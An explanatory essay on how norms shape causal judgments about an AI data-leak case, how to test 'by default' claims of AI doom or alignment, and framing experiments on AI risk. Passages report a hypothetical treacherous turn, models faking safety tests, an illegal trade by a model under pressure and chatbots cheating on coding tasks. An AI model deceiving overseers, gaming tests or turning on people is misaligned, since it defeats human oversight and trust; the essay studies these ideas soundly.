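Two of the stories in Güver and Kneer's later paper avoid this problem. In one, Lauren launches coloured powder over a festival crowd, and Mark's cigarette sets the powder alight. In the other, sparks from a builder's saw set fire to rubbish bags Mark left outside his building. Some participants read a single version of a story, while others saw a version with a broken rule next to one with no rule. The table shows how much the broken rule raised Mark's causal rating, as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference in average ratings divided by the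 spread of the answers.

| Story | Rule that Mark broke | Versions read separately | Versions side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festival | No smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Festival | No going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Festival | Wear a green cap, for a world record attempt | 0.45 | about 0 |
| Rubbish bags | Leave nothing near the entrance | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Rubbish bags | Use blue bags (his were grey) | 1.08 | 0.40 |
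| Rubbish bags | Tie the bags with a sailor's knot | 0.89 | 0.13 |

Participants who saw only one version gave Mark a higher causal rating when he broke a rule by not wearing a green cap, even though a cap would not have stopped the powder from burning. When participants could compare versions, more than 80% gave the same causal rating to the man who broke the cap rule and the man who had no rule to break. But when the rule was a smoking ban, about two-thirds of those who compared versions still gave the two men different ratings.

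Güver and Kneer conclude that the effect of pointless rules is a bias that comes from blame. In their statistical analysis, differences in blame accounted for the differences in causal ratings. That fits Alicke's explanation, but it can't show that the blame came first, because participants gave both ratings after reading the whole story. The side-by-side result also can't show exactly why people changed their answers. Some may have thought harder about the rule, while others may have noticed that the stories were nearly identical and wanted to look consistent. In either case, most were unwilling to rate the two men differently because of a cap.

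Defenders of the counterfactual explanation have another reply, which Güver and Kneer acknowledge. On that view, participants' judgments depend on what they *believe* would have happened, and nobody asked them whether they thought a cap would have made the injuries less likely, though it would be strange if they thought so.

Alicke's explanation therefore seems the best one for the effect of pointless rules, but blame can hardly explain every case, since unlikely dice rolls have a similar effect. More than one of the explanations may well be right. In the release case, suppose that the developer had also filed its launch form in the wrong format. By analogy with the pointless rules, someone who read about the form might rate the developer as more of a cause of the leak, but the formatting error shouldn't affect that judgment. The missing security test is more like the smoking ban, because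 finishing the test would have prevented the leak. The experiments don't show that people are wrong to let a relevant rule influence their causal judgments.

### Ranking possible worlds

Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of causation should include norms. Halpern and Hitchcock think a definition of actual causation needs them, because equations alone cannot distinguish some cases that people judge very differently. In one example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, so the equation has the same form as the one for the forest fire that either lightning or a match could start. Because the match counts as a cause of the fire, a definition based only on equations must also count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, although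 most people would say it was not.

"Graded Causation and Defaults" ranks possible worlds by normality, where a world is a value for each variable. To show that a factor was a cause, we need a witness, which is a world where the factor is different and the outcome does not occur. The paper also requires the witness to be at least as normal as what actually happened. One factor is a better cause than another if its most normal witness ranks higher than the other's.

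The witness for the antidote is a world with poison and no antidote. That world is less normal than the actual one in that people seldom poison coffee, but more normal in that people seldom add antidotes. Halpern and Hitchcock do not require every pair of worlds to be ranked, and they leave this pair unranked. The witness therefore fails the requirement, so the antidote is not a cause.

The method also applies to omissions. In another of their examples, a homeowner goes away in hot weather, a neighbour does not water the flowers, and the flowers die. We can add a gardener whom the homeowner has hired to water them. Let *G* be 1 if the gardener waters the flowers and 0 if not, let *N* be the same for the neighbour, and let *D* be 1 if the flowers die. Given the heat,

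*D* = (1 − *G*) × (1 − *N*).

Nobody waters the flowers, so *D* is 1. There are two witnesses to consider:

| World | *G* | *N* | *D* | Normality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener waters the flowers | 1 | 0 | 0 | Above what happened |
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Neighbour waters the flowers | 0 | 1 | 0 | Below what happened |

The gardener was supposed to water the flowers, so the world where he waters them is more normal than what happened, and his failure is a cause. The world where the neighbour waters them is less normal than what happened, because nobody expected her to help, so her failure is not a cause. If she had promised to water them, that world would rank higher in normality and her failure would also be a cause, but the equation would stay the same.

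This is a strong argument against trying to remove every norm from a causal judgment. The equation treats the gardener, the neighbour and anybody else who could have watered the flowers alike. Similarly, if a developer releases a model that nobody has tested, its competitors and every university security laboratory also failed to test it, and any of them might have found the weakness. A norm about who should test a model distinguishes the developer from the rest.

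### Who chooses the ranking?

Philosophers who agree about the equation for the flowers still disagree about whether the neighbour's omission is a cause. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions cause anything, while David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer count them as genuine causes. Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give them a secondary status, and Sarah McGrath thinks an omission's status depends on what the person was supposed to do. Halpern and Hitchcock show that a suitable normality ranking can reproduce each of these positions. For example, ranking inaction as more normal than action in every case gives Beebee and Moore's answer.

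Halpern and Hitchcock see this flexibility as an advantage because it explains how people can agree on the facts and disagree about the causes. The objection is that a modeller can choose the ranking to get the answer he wants. In the release case, the developer's lawyer could rank early release as more normal than finishing the test. The world where the staff finish the test would then be less normal than what happened, and the release would no longer count as a cause, even though the leak would not have occurred without it. A lawyer for the clinic could reverse the ranking and get the opposite answer.

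Halpern and Hitchcock reply that people can defend and criticise a ranking on rational grounds, and that a lawyer would have to argue for one in court. That is fair, but the argument could be difficult. In their paper on modelling, they warn that adding defaults makes a causal model harder to justify, because "normality" can mean several things. The developer's lawyer might support the ranking with a count of early releases, the clinic's lawyer might support the opposite one with a safety policy, and they could both be right about their own evidence.

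Adding a missing fact to a causal model can sometimes make a norm unnecessary. Halpern and Hitchcock describe another solution to the bodyguard example as "arguably preferable". It adds a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison. Because there was no poison, the antidote is no longer a cause under their original definition, and nobody has to decide how normal poisoning is. A modeller who wants to add a norm should therefore first check whether the equations leave out part of what happened.

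Normality rankings can also benefit people who are habitually negligent. Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock whether people could escape moral responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence, using the example of a neighbour who has been asked to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that the neighbour would be just as culpable, but that people might see her as less of a cause and assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing her. A developer known for shipping untested models might benefit in the same way if observers start asking why anyone relied on it.

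### Is causation itself normative?

McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, accepts that norms influence causal judgments and grants that the ordinary concept of causation may be normative, but she denies that this shows causation itself depends on norms. She argues that, intuitively, causes would have had their effects in much the same way if humans had never evolved. A theory that makes causation depend on social rules has to reject this intuition. Norms can also conflict, and if we choose between them according to our interests, then on such a theory what caused what will depend on our interests.

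In her alternative, causal relativism, a factor is a cause relative to a set of possibilities. In the example where a professor and an assistant each took a pen, the professor's act made the difference relative to the possibility that only the assistant takes one, and the assistant's act made the difference relative to the possibility that only the professor does. Both relations hold whatever the department's rules are. The rules lead people to consider the first possibility and ignore the second, which explains the experimental results without making causation itself normative.

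McDonald also answers Hitchcock and Knobe's argument about why people have a concept of actual causation. In their view, someone who knows how every factor in a situation depends on the others can already explain and predict events. They argue that singling out actual causes as well would be pointless unless it helped people decide where to intervene, and norms guide that decision. McDonald replies that people may have the concept for a different reason. They learn about causes partly from cues they can observe in a single event, such as two objects touching or one thing happening just before another. The concept could have grown out of this learning, however people use it now.

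Both theories fit the experiments, so the experiments cannot settle whether causation depends on norms. The theories differ more in what the developer's lawyer could say under each. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's definition, a lawyer whose ranking was accepted could say that the release was not an actual cause of the leak. Under McDonald's, the lawyer could say only that the release was not a cause relative to certain possibilities, and would have to admit that it was a cause relative to others. McDonald's wording seems safer for an incident report because it lets readers see what the writer has assumed.

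### Changing only the norms

Without settling this dispute, an investigator can state the causal structure and the norms separately, then change only the norms and see which part of the judgment changes. This check combines Halpern and Hitchcock's separation of equations from normality with Güver and Kneer's side-by-side comparison. It is an inference from their work, and they did not test it on people investigating AI incidents.

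The investigator first describes the causal structure without using the words "default", "reckless" or "standard practice". In the release case, the leak needed both the early release and the user's request, and finishing the test would have prevented it. The investigator then lists the norms, which are how often comparable developers release early and what the law and company policy required, and notes whether obeying each rule would have changed the outcome. Some rules are also based on evidence about the risk. If a regulator banned early release because untested models had often leaked data, those earlier leaks belong in the description of the causal structure.

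Next, the investigator writes two versions of the case that differ only in a norm, and reads them together. In one, company policy lets staff finish testing after launch. In the other, it forbids this. The model, the weakness and the request are the same in both. The investigator answers three questions about each version:

- Would the leak have happened if the staff had finished the test first?
- How far did the early release cause the leak?
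- How much blame does the developer deserve?

The answer to the first question should be the same for both versions, because the causal structure is the same. If the answers differ, the investigator has let a norm influence a factual judgment and should correct that judgment. Blame may reasonably differ, since in one version the developer broke a rule that would have prevented the harm.

If the causal rating differs between the two versions, how to treat the difference depends on what the rating is for. An investigator deciding which practice to change can reasonably give more weight to the forbidden release, because enforcing the existing policy would have prevented the leak. But the difference isn't evidence that the leak depended more on the release in one version than in the other. If the versions differ only in whether the developer filed its launch form correctly, any change in the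 rating is a bias to discard.

Investigators should check foreseeability separately, because knowing the outcome can distort judgments of it. In a further experiment with the rubbish bags, Güver and Kneer told some of their 960 participants about the fire before asking how foreseeable injuries were, and told others only afterwards. Participants thought injuries somewhat more foreseeable when Mark had used the wrong colour of bag, but only if they already knew about the fire. An investigator should therefore use a description that stops before the leak to judge what the developer could have foreseen.

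## Testing a claim that AI will go badly, or well, by default

Claims that AI will end in catastrophe "by default", or will turn out well by default, are about the future, and readers often can't tell from the wording what would count against them. Most of these claims are much easier to judge when rewritten as "if" statements.

### Finding the "if"

A reader can take a "by default" claim apart in four steps:

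1. Find the condition under which the author expects the outcome.
2. Write down what the author assumes will stay the same.
3. Estimate how likely the condition is, and how likely the outcome is with and without it.
4. Set aside any claim about who has to prove what, and deal with it separately.

The condition is often in the next sentence or in a footnote. It may be that nobody takes countermeasures, that governments leave companies alone, that developers keep using today's methods, or that somebody builds superintelligence. If the text states no condition, the claim is probably a forecast, and readers can fairly ask what odds the author would accept on it.

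Two authors can state the same condition and still assume different things. "If nobody takes countermeasures" could mean that companies drop the safety work they already do, or that they keep doing it and add nothing. Some authors also assume that rivals will go ahead whatever any one company does.

For the estimates, let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody takes countermeasures, *b* the chance if people do take them, and *q* the chance that they will. Then

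forecast = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*.

The figures from the earlier leak example (80%, 10% and 90%) give 17% again, and "catastrophe is the default" could refer to either the 80% or the 17%.

The forecast alone also hides a good deal. Suppose that Nadia and Tom, two invented forecasters, give these estimates:

| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe without countermeasures (*a*) | 80% | 20% |
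| Catastrophe with countermeasures (*b*) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of countermeasures (*q*) | 90% | 30% |
| Forecast | 17% | 17% |

Nadia and Tom would accept the same bet on catastrophe, but Nadia might call catastrophe the default and Tom would not. They also disagree about what to do. If everybody gave up on countermeasures, Nadia's forecast would rise to 80% and Tom's only to 20%. Nadia should worry a lot about *q*, because each ten-point fall in *q* adds seven points to her forecast. If *q* fell below about 43%, she would think catastrophe more likely than not.

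If people take countermeasures and nothing goes wrong, they learn something about *b* but almost nothing about *a*. Anyone who then says the pessimists were wrong has some evidence against a forecast of catastrophe, but hardly any against Nadia's 80%. This is convenient for pessimists, because the claim they care about most may never be tested.

The 80% also needs care, because people tend to act when they see danger. Suppose that AI is hard to control in half of possible futures and easy in the other half. Without countermeasures, catastrophe follows in 90% of the hard futures and 10% of the easy ones. People notice which kind they are in, so they act in 90% of the hard futures but only 10% of the easy ones. The futures in which nobody acts are then mostly easy, and only 18% of them end in catastrophe. If nobody acted in *any* future, 50% would. The 18% is the right figure for the formula,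 because the formula describes the cases in which people do nothing. An author who says what would happen by default usually means the counterfactual 50%.

### Conditions in the arguments for doom

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" The philosopher John Danaher reconstructed its argument from three ideas on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. And almost any final goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources, including those people live on and the atoms in their bodies. In Danaher's reconstruction, these ideas imply that the first superintelligence *could* have the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

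That is weaker than the chapter title suggests, and so is Bostrom's own phrase. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes him calling existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself very quickly. The claim is conditional on that explosion, which Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, describes as only "a serious possibility". Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) puts the claim more strongly, listing as one step of the argument that the default outcome is "(very likely) doom".

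Agar accuses Bostrom of conflating two claims. The first is that progress in AI will probably produce an unstoppable superintelligence that sets out to exterminate humanity. The second is that *if* a superintelligence formed such a goal, people could do little about it. Agar thinks Bostrom's thought experiments support only the second claim, but that only the first would justify slowing AI development. He expects researchers to learn how to control advanced AI while building it, much as engineers can expect to build longer-lasting car batteries without yet knowing how. He contrasts this with capturing a live Tyrannosaurus, where no existing technology points towards a solution.

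The distinction is a good one, but the comparison with batteries is less convincing. Engineers can measure a battery's range, and it has been rising for years. Nine years after Agar wrote, optimists and pessimists about AI agreed in a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that nobody had solved alignment even for the systems of the day. Alignment is the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with people's values. Agar gave no deadline, so he may still be right. But a solution that arrives after the first superintelligence would be of little use, and his argument doesn't show which will come first.

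Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about AI risk, states the condition along with the claim. He argues that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI, disaster is likely by default "in the absence of specific countermeasures", where "likely" means more than 50/50. He separately discusses whether people will take countermeasures, and fears that they may do very little because the danger will not be obvious and the commercial pressure will be strong. A reader can therefore accept his estimate of *a* while being more hopeful than he is about *q*.

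The conditions attached to a forecast are harder to keep track of in the writings of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) forecasts human extinction under three conditions. It calls extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding, and the default outcome "if governments do not intervene to halt development on this technology". It also says that MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction "upward of 90%" without "an aggressive near-term policy response".

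These conditions differ. An aggressive response might stop short of a halt. The first version applies only if superintelligence is built, while the 90% also covers cases where governments do nothing and researchers still fail to build it. None of the three is a forecast, since MIRI also thinks that a strong enough response could avert catastrophe. A journalist who reported that "MIRI puts the chance of extinction above 90%" would be assuming that no such response will come. Someone who gave such a response a 30% chance, and thought it would cut the risk from 90% to 10%, would put the overall risk at a lower but still alarming 66% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1).

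MIRI's research agenda from the same year, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, uses "default" in several senses. In its view, "the default trajectory has a high likelihood of catastrophe", where the trajectory seems to be the world's present course. Its claim about loss of control, mentioned earlier, applies only if somebody builds superintelligence soon. Its comparison of policies lists "easy to implement (default)" as an advantage of light-touch regulation, which leaves companies mostly free to do as they like. This policy is the default only in the sense that governments need not decide anything new. The agenda calls it untenable and predicts that governments will get more involved as AI becomes important to armies and economies. MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda, from April 2026, still described light-touch regulation as close to the current state of affairs.

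The agenda is inconsistent about whether "the default" includes more government involvement. This doesn't make its conclusions wrong, but anyone who quotes them should say which default they assume.

### Conditions in the arguments for alignment

Optimists use the phrase just as loosely. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, asks what happens if "AI continues on its current trajectory", meaning that developers add more data and computing power and keep whatever seems to work in practice. He thinks AI might then end up aligned without anyone finding a reliable method for aligning it. He puts the chance at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

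Wentworth's argument has two stages. Neural networks trained to predict things often develop a simple internal representation of a concept such as "tree", because the concept sums up what matters about a tree at a distance. He gives a 70% chance that they will represent human values in a similarly simple way. Developers then train the system on data about what people want. This data is always an imperfect stand-in for human values, but the easiest way for the system to fit it might be to use the representation it already has. Wentworth gives this a 10–20% chance if the first stage works. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, which agrees with his overall figure.

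In his title, "by default" means "without a special method". It doesn't mean that alignment is likely, since by his own estimate it fails about nine times in ten. A reader who saw only the title could easily take him for an optimist.

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, the AI researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso makes the forecast in the title, though he is only "fairly convinced" of it. His main reason is that language models have become better at following their developers' intentions as they have become more capable, which he thinks the classic arguments for doom did not predict. He cites an experiment in which a model playing a stock trader made an illegal trade under pressure, but almost never did so when its instructions strongly discouraged it. In another study, researchers trained a model against a lie detector and reduced its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

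In both examples, though, somebody intervened, by changing the instructions or training the model not to lie. Garriga-Alonso also wants developers to keep doing "all the obvious things for alignment", and he expects the existing tools to be enough. His default therefore includes a fair number of countermeasures. He and Karnofsky could both be right, even though they seem to contradict each other, because disaster could be likely without countermeasures and unlikely with them, as in Nadia's table. They would still disagree about whether the ordinary tools are good enough, which is a much better question to debate than what happens "by default".

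### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from a different default. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly but gradually. They aim to describe "the median outcome" and do not try to quantify probabilities.

The median is the middle outcome in a ranking of all the possibilities from worst to best, so we can learn little from it about the worst ones. Nadia thinks there is a 17% chance of catastrophe, so her median outcome doesn't include one. She could accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor write without lowering that estimate.

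The word "normal" also causes confusion. In a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction". They think AI will probably spread like earlier technologies, and that people ought to treat it like those technologies. Evidence that hospitals adopt software slowly could support the prediction, but it would not show that governments should regulate AI like any other product. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title in an ideal world. A legal scholar writing for Jotwell, a site that reviews legal research, liked the label but predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation".

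The condition behind their view is clearest in the joint essay in Asterisk. Their co-authors wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario, also from April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up dramatically. The two groups defined "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

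So the two groups mostly disagree about how likely the condition is. In November 2025, the *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory, because they think it requires long experience in the real world. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had argued in an earlier reply that AI's ability to improve itself was a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that better technical design would not remove the obstacles outside the system, and that Alexander was talking past them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response by oliviahelens, suggested that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but people's reasons for liking the essay aren't evidence about AI.

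Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to the calculations above. According to Austin ML Journal Club's summary in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they think AI risk probabilities lack the kind of basis insurers have when they price a policy. They have a point. If a reader can say only that *a* lies between 20% and 90%, *b* between 1% and 20%, and *q* between 30% and 90%, the forecast could be anything from 3% to 69%, which is too wide to be much use. But two people can still use the breakdown to find where they disagree, even if neither trusts the numbers.

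### Who has to prove what

Courts presume that a defendant is innocent so that they can reach a verdict when the evidence is inconclusive. The presumption is not an estimate of how many defendants are innocent. In debates about AI, people often argue over who bears the burden of proof as if the answer would show how likely catastrophe is.

Some pessimists put the burden of proof on optimists. The forum post defending a "default-failure" frame pointed out that first attempts at new technology, such as test launches of rockets, tend to fail, and so do systems that must withstand a clever adversary. The post's author thinks advanced AI involves both difficulties. If so, being unsure what will happen is no reason for optimism.

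Another argument is that an AI probably won't have goals that are safe for humanity, because such goals are a tiny fraction of those it might have. In the same way, you can be confident that the most distant Earth-sized planet in the galaxy doesn't have continents shaped like ours, although you know nothing about it, because ours are one arrangement among an enormous number. Critics reply that nobody understands the range of possible goals well enough to say how small the safe fraction is. Developers also don't pick goals at random, so the dispute is largely about how well training can steer a system towards safe ones. Both arguments are reasons for giving *a* a high value. They should be judged as evidence, and calling the conclusion a default doesn't make them stronger.

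Optimists have tried to shift the burden of proof onto those who predict catastrophe. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the best-known attempt, criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that AI trained with methods like today's will have alien preferences and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and his colleagues run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, rather than a demonstration of a hostile superintelligence, and they say that Yudkowsky and Soares have no such theory.

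Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence. When chatbots behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training would make them act friendly whatever their real aims were. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everybody, which is possible but isn't plausible without specific evidence. When chatbots behave badly, by cheating on coding tasks or praising Hitler, Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a sign of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are familiar human faults.

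When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that a logical argument about future systems can be sound before anyone has data, especially if the dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable systems. The same reader complained that critics dismiss the set-up as artificial when researchers produce deceptive behaviour in the laboratory. Another argued that human preferences can be dangerous too, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be frightening.

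Bostrom had long before given a reason to distrust good behaviour. In a passage from his book, reprinted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes when it is strong. Developers would see AI become safer as it became smarter, until the pattern reversed. Danaher raised a problem with this idea in 2014. If an AI can always be hiding its aims, it seems that no evidence could rule out a treacherous turn.

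Evidence can change an estimate without ruling anything out. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% suspicion that its model is hiding dangerous aims. If 95% of safe models and 90% of deceptive ones would pass its tests, a pass should lower that suspicion only to 19%. If staff could follow the model's reasoning well enough that only half of deceptive models would pass, a pass should lower it to 12%. These figures are made up, but they suggest that good behaviour is weak evidence when a deceptive model could easily fake it and stronger evidence when it could not. Researchers can investigate how easily a model could fake it. Someone on either side who says no test result would change their estimate is no longer making a claim about evidence.

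Narayanan and Kapoor are open to a similar charge. In their guide, they call their thesis "almost tautological" for many readers and write that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it, because they predict slow effects on society rather than slow technical progress. That reasoning is fair, but it means that much of the news about AI can't count against the thesis. To their credit, they have also said what would count against it. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In the joint essay, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

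Governments have to decide what to do before any of this is settled. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, gives reasons for expecting a stronger case from those who want restrictions. When governments restrict what AI companies may release, they argue, the burden falls on toolmakers rather than on the people who misuse the tools, and the public also loses beneficial uses. They consider a restriction even more extraordinary if a milder measure could deal with the same risk.

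These reasons concern the consequences of acting wrongly and don't change the probability of catastrophe. The simplest way to weigh those consequences is to multiply the harm of a catastrophe by how much a countermeasure would reduce its probability, then compare the result with the countermeasure's cost. Nadia and Tom have identical forecasts, but Nadia thinks countermeasures cut the chance of catastrophe by 70 percentage points, while Tom thinks they cut it by 10. If the countermeasures cost a fifth as much as the catastrophe, Nadia should adopt them and Tom should not, and neither needs a presumption to decide.

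### The reversal test

People may also favour a course of action just because they are already on it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this status quo bias when the preference is a mistake. They describe a survey in which California electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and some with an unreliable one, were asked to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with a reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they already had, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with an unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

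Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. When someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, the test asks whether they think it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present amount happens to be about the best one, since most amounts of most things are not. If they can't, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord were writing about human intelligence, which many people think would make the world worse if it were raised, but which hardly anyone wants to lower.

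They discuss four ways to answer the challenge. Evolution may already have tuned the quantity, as it probably has with the size of the human heart. Making the change may take more money and effort than it is worth, which might be why the United States hasn't gone metric. The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. Or the change may benefit only people who would not otherwise exist, to whom some ethical theories say we owe nothing.

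Bostrom and Ord did not apply the test to the pace of AI development, but doing so is easy. Someone who opposes slowing down should say whether they would like to speed up and, if not, explain why the present speed is about right. That looks difficult, because the speed results from chip supplies, investment and competition, and nobody chose it for safety. People who want to go faster or slower don't have this problem, because they aren't defending the current pace.

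However, the result changes if the quantity is how capable the best AI is. Someone who wants to pause opposes more capable AI. If they don't want less capable AI either, they are the one who has to explain why today's level is best. They could answer that people have some experience of today's systems, while a more capable one might do irreversible harm. Bostrom and Ord would accept this only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains, so the argument again depends on the probabilities.

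When the test is applied to the speed of AI development, it counts against people who want to continue at the current speed, but when it is applied to AI capability, it counts against people who want to pause. The results differ because AI development is a process that changes the world as it continues. "The status quo" could mean either that process or the world as it is now, and whoever applies the test has to choose one first.

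The reversal test is also less conclusive for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, and a complete halt is the largest possible cut in speed. A person could consistently want AI development to go 10% slower and still oppose stopping it. The test also doesn't account for whether a change is reversible, which matters here because governments can lift a pause, perhaps with some losses, while extinction is permanent.

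Bostrom and Ord's stronger version, the double reversal test, also works poorly here. In their example, a poison in the water supply slightly damages people's brains, and doctors use gene therapy to restore their intelligence. Years later the poison disappears, so people are about to become cleverer than they were at the start. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this, which suggests that greater intelligence was good all along. For AI, imagine that a chip shortage slows development and governments spend money to restore the old speed. When the shortage ends, development is about to go faster than ever. Many people would find it sensible to stop the spending and keep the old speed. The test can't tell us much without a reaction as strong as the one against poisoning the water.

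### When the default changes

Several of these claims are about a "current" or "default" trajectory, so their meaning depends on when they were made. In its April 2026 summary of its agenda, MIRI dated its description of light-touch regulation to that month, which was sensible because it also expects governments to get more involved. Once they do, "the default trajectory" will mean something different from what it meant in 2025.

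Not every new measure counts as a countermeasure in this sense, though. Nadia's *b* is the chance of catastrophe after countermeasures that make a real difference. Suppose a government makes companies wait a month before releasing a new model. The wait may not make a real difference, and if Nadia counted it as a countermeasure anyway, she would lower her estimate from 80% to 10% because of a measure that may barely reduce the risk.

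Even a weak measure could change what people regard as normal. If leading companies routinely waited before releasing a new model, a company that rushed ahead would look like the exception. Experiments on abnormal causes suggest that observers would then be more likely to name its haste as the cause of a later accident, although those experiments did not involve AI companies. Survey experiments could separately test whether wording such as "the default" changes readers' estimates of risk.

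Forecasts also go out of date because people misjudge the pace of change. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about a lot, write in their guide that his predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate". They add that his predictions about its effects on society mostly got the direction wrong, which he has conceded.

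Technical progress can also be very sudden. MIRI points out in *The Problem* that AI for the board game Go went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. In 2025, MIRI did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, though it would have been only moderately surprised if it took two decades.

Someone who treats slow progress as the default may therefore overestimate how much time there is to prepare. Suppose Nadia thought countermeasures were 90% likely because she expected governments to have five years to agree on them. If they turn out to have two, she might lower that figure to 50%, and her forecast would rise from 17% to 45%. The forecast would rise because she expects AI sooner, even though her view of how dangerous it is hasn't changed.

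Rapid technical progress would count less directly against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect its effects to be slow. In the joint essay, both groups thought it possible that AI would outscore human experts on the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but Narayanan and Kapoor said this would not show that AI could replace software engineers. Kokotajlo's mixed record gives their distinction some support. It isn't safe to assume the fastest possible progress, either. Between April and November 2025, the three *AI 2027* authors who signed the joint essay moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later.

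## Measuring whether a framing changes an audience's view of AI risk

Someone who reads that catastrophe is "the default" might worry more about AI, or might decide that trying to prevent catastrophe is pointless. Researchers can test which reaction is more common by giving randomly assigned groups different texts and then asking everyone the same questions. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) distinguish slight shifts in grammar or wording from wholesale changes to a message. Most of the experiments on AI made wholesale changes, whereas a default label can leave the facts unchanged.

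### Good and bad news about AI

In May 2024, about 3,000 US adults took part in an experiment on views of AI. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, such as better diagnosis and personalised teaching. Others read an article of similar length on its risks, and a control group read only a definition of AI. Participants then rated AI's likely effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The article on benefits raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the article on risks lowered it by 0.80. The article on risks also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points on another seven-point scale.

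Those articles had little in common except their topics, so the experiment can't show whether one phrase matters. Shorter texts seem to have less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, participants who read a sentence about social progress supported AI more than those who read one about AI's dangers, including the end of humanity. But support for developing AI differed little, at 59% in the first group, 55% in the second and 58% among people who read neither sentence.

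In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested news about AI and the environment on 2,142 people in the United States. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and the control group averaged 8.5. The good news raised the average by 20.5 points, and the bad news lowered it by 29.4. Citing a scientist rather than a news article made almost no difference.

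Views on regulation changed much less. The bad news raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale of the same length, and the good news lowered it by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant. But the good news raised support for government subsidies of AI-enabled heating and cooling systems by 15.4 points, perhaps because the good news was about energy use in buildings. Calling an outcome the default doesn't point to any particular policy, so it might change how much risk people see without changing their views on regulation much.

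### Dates, certainty and themes

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of their 2,440 US participants that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. Nearer dates generally did not increase concern about job loss, or support for job retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. Taken together, the three forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but didn't change their policy preferences.

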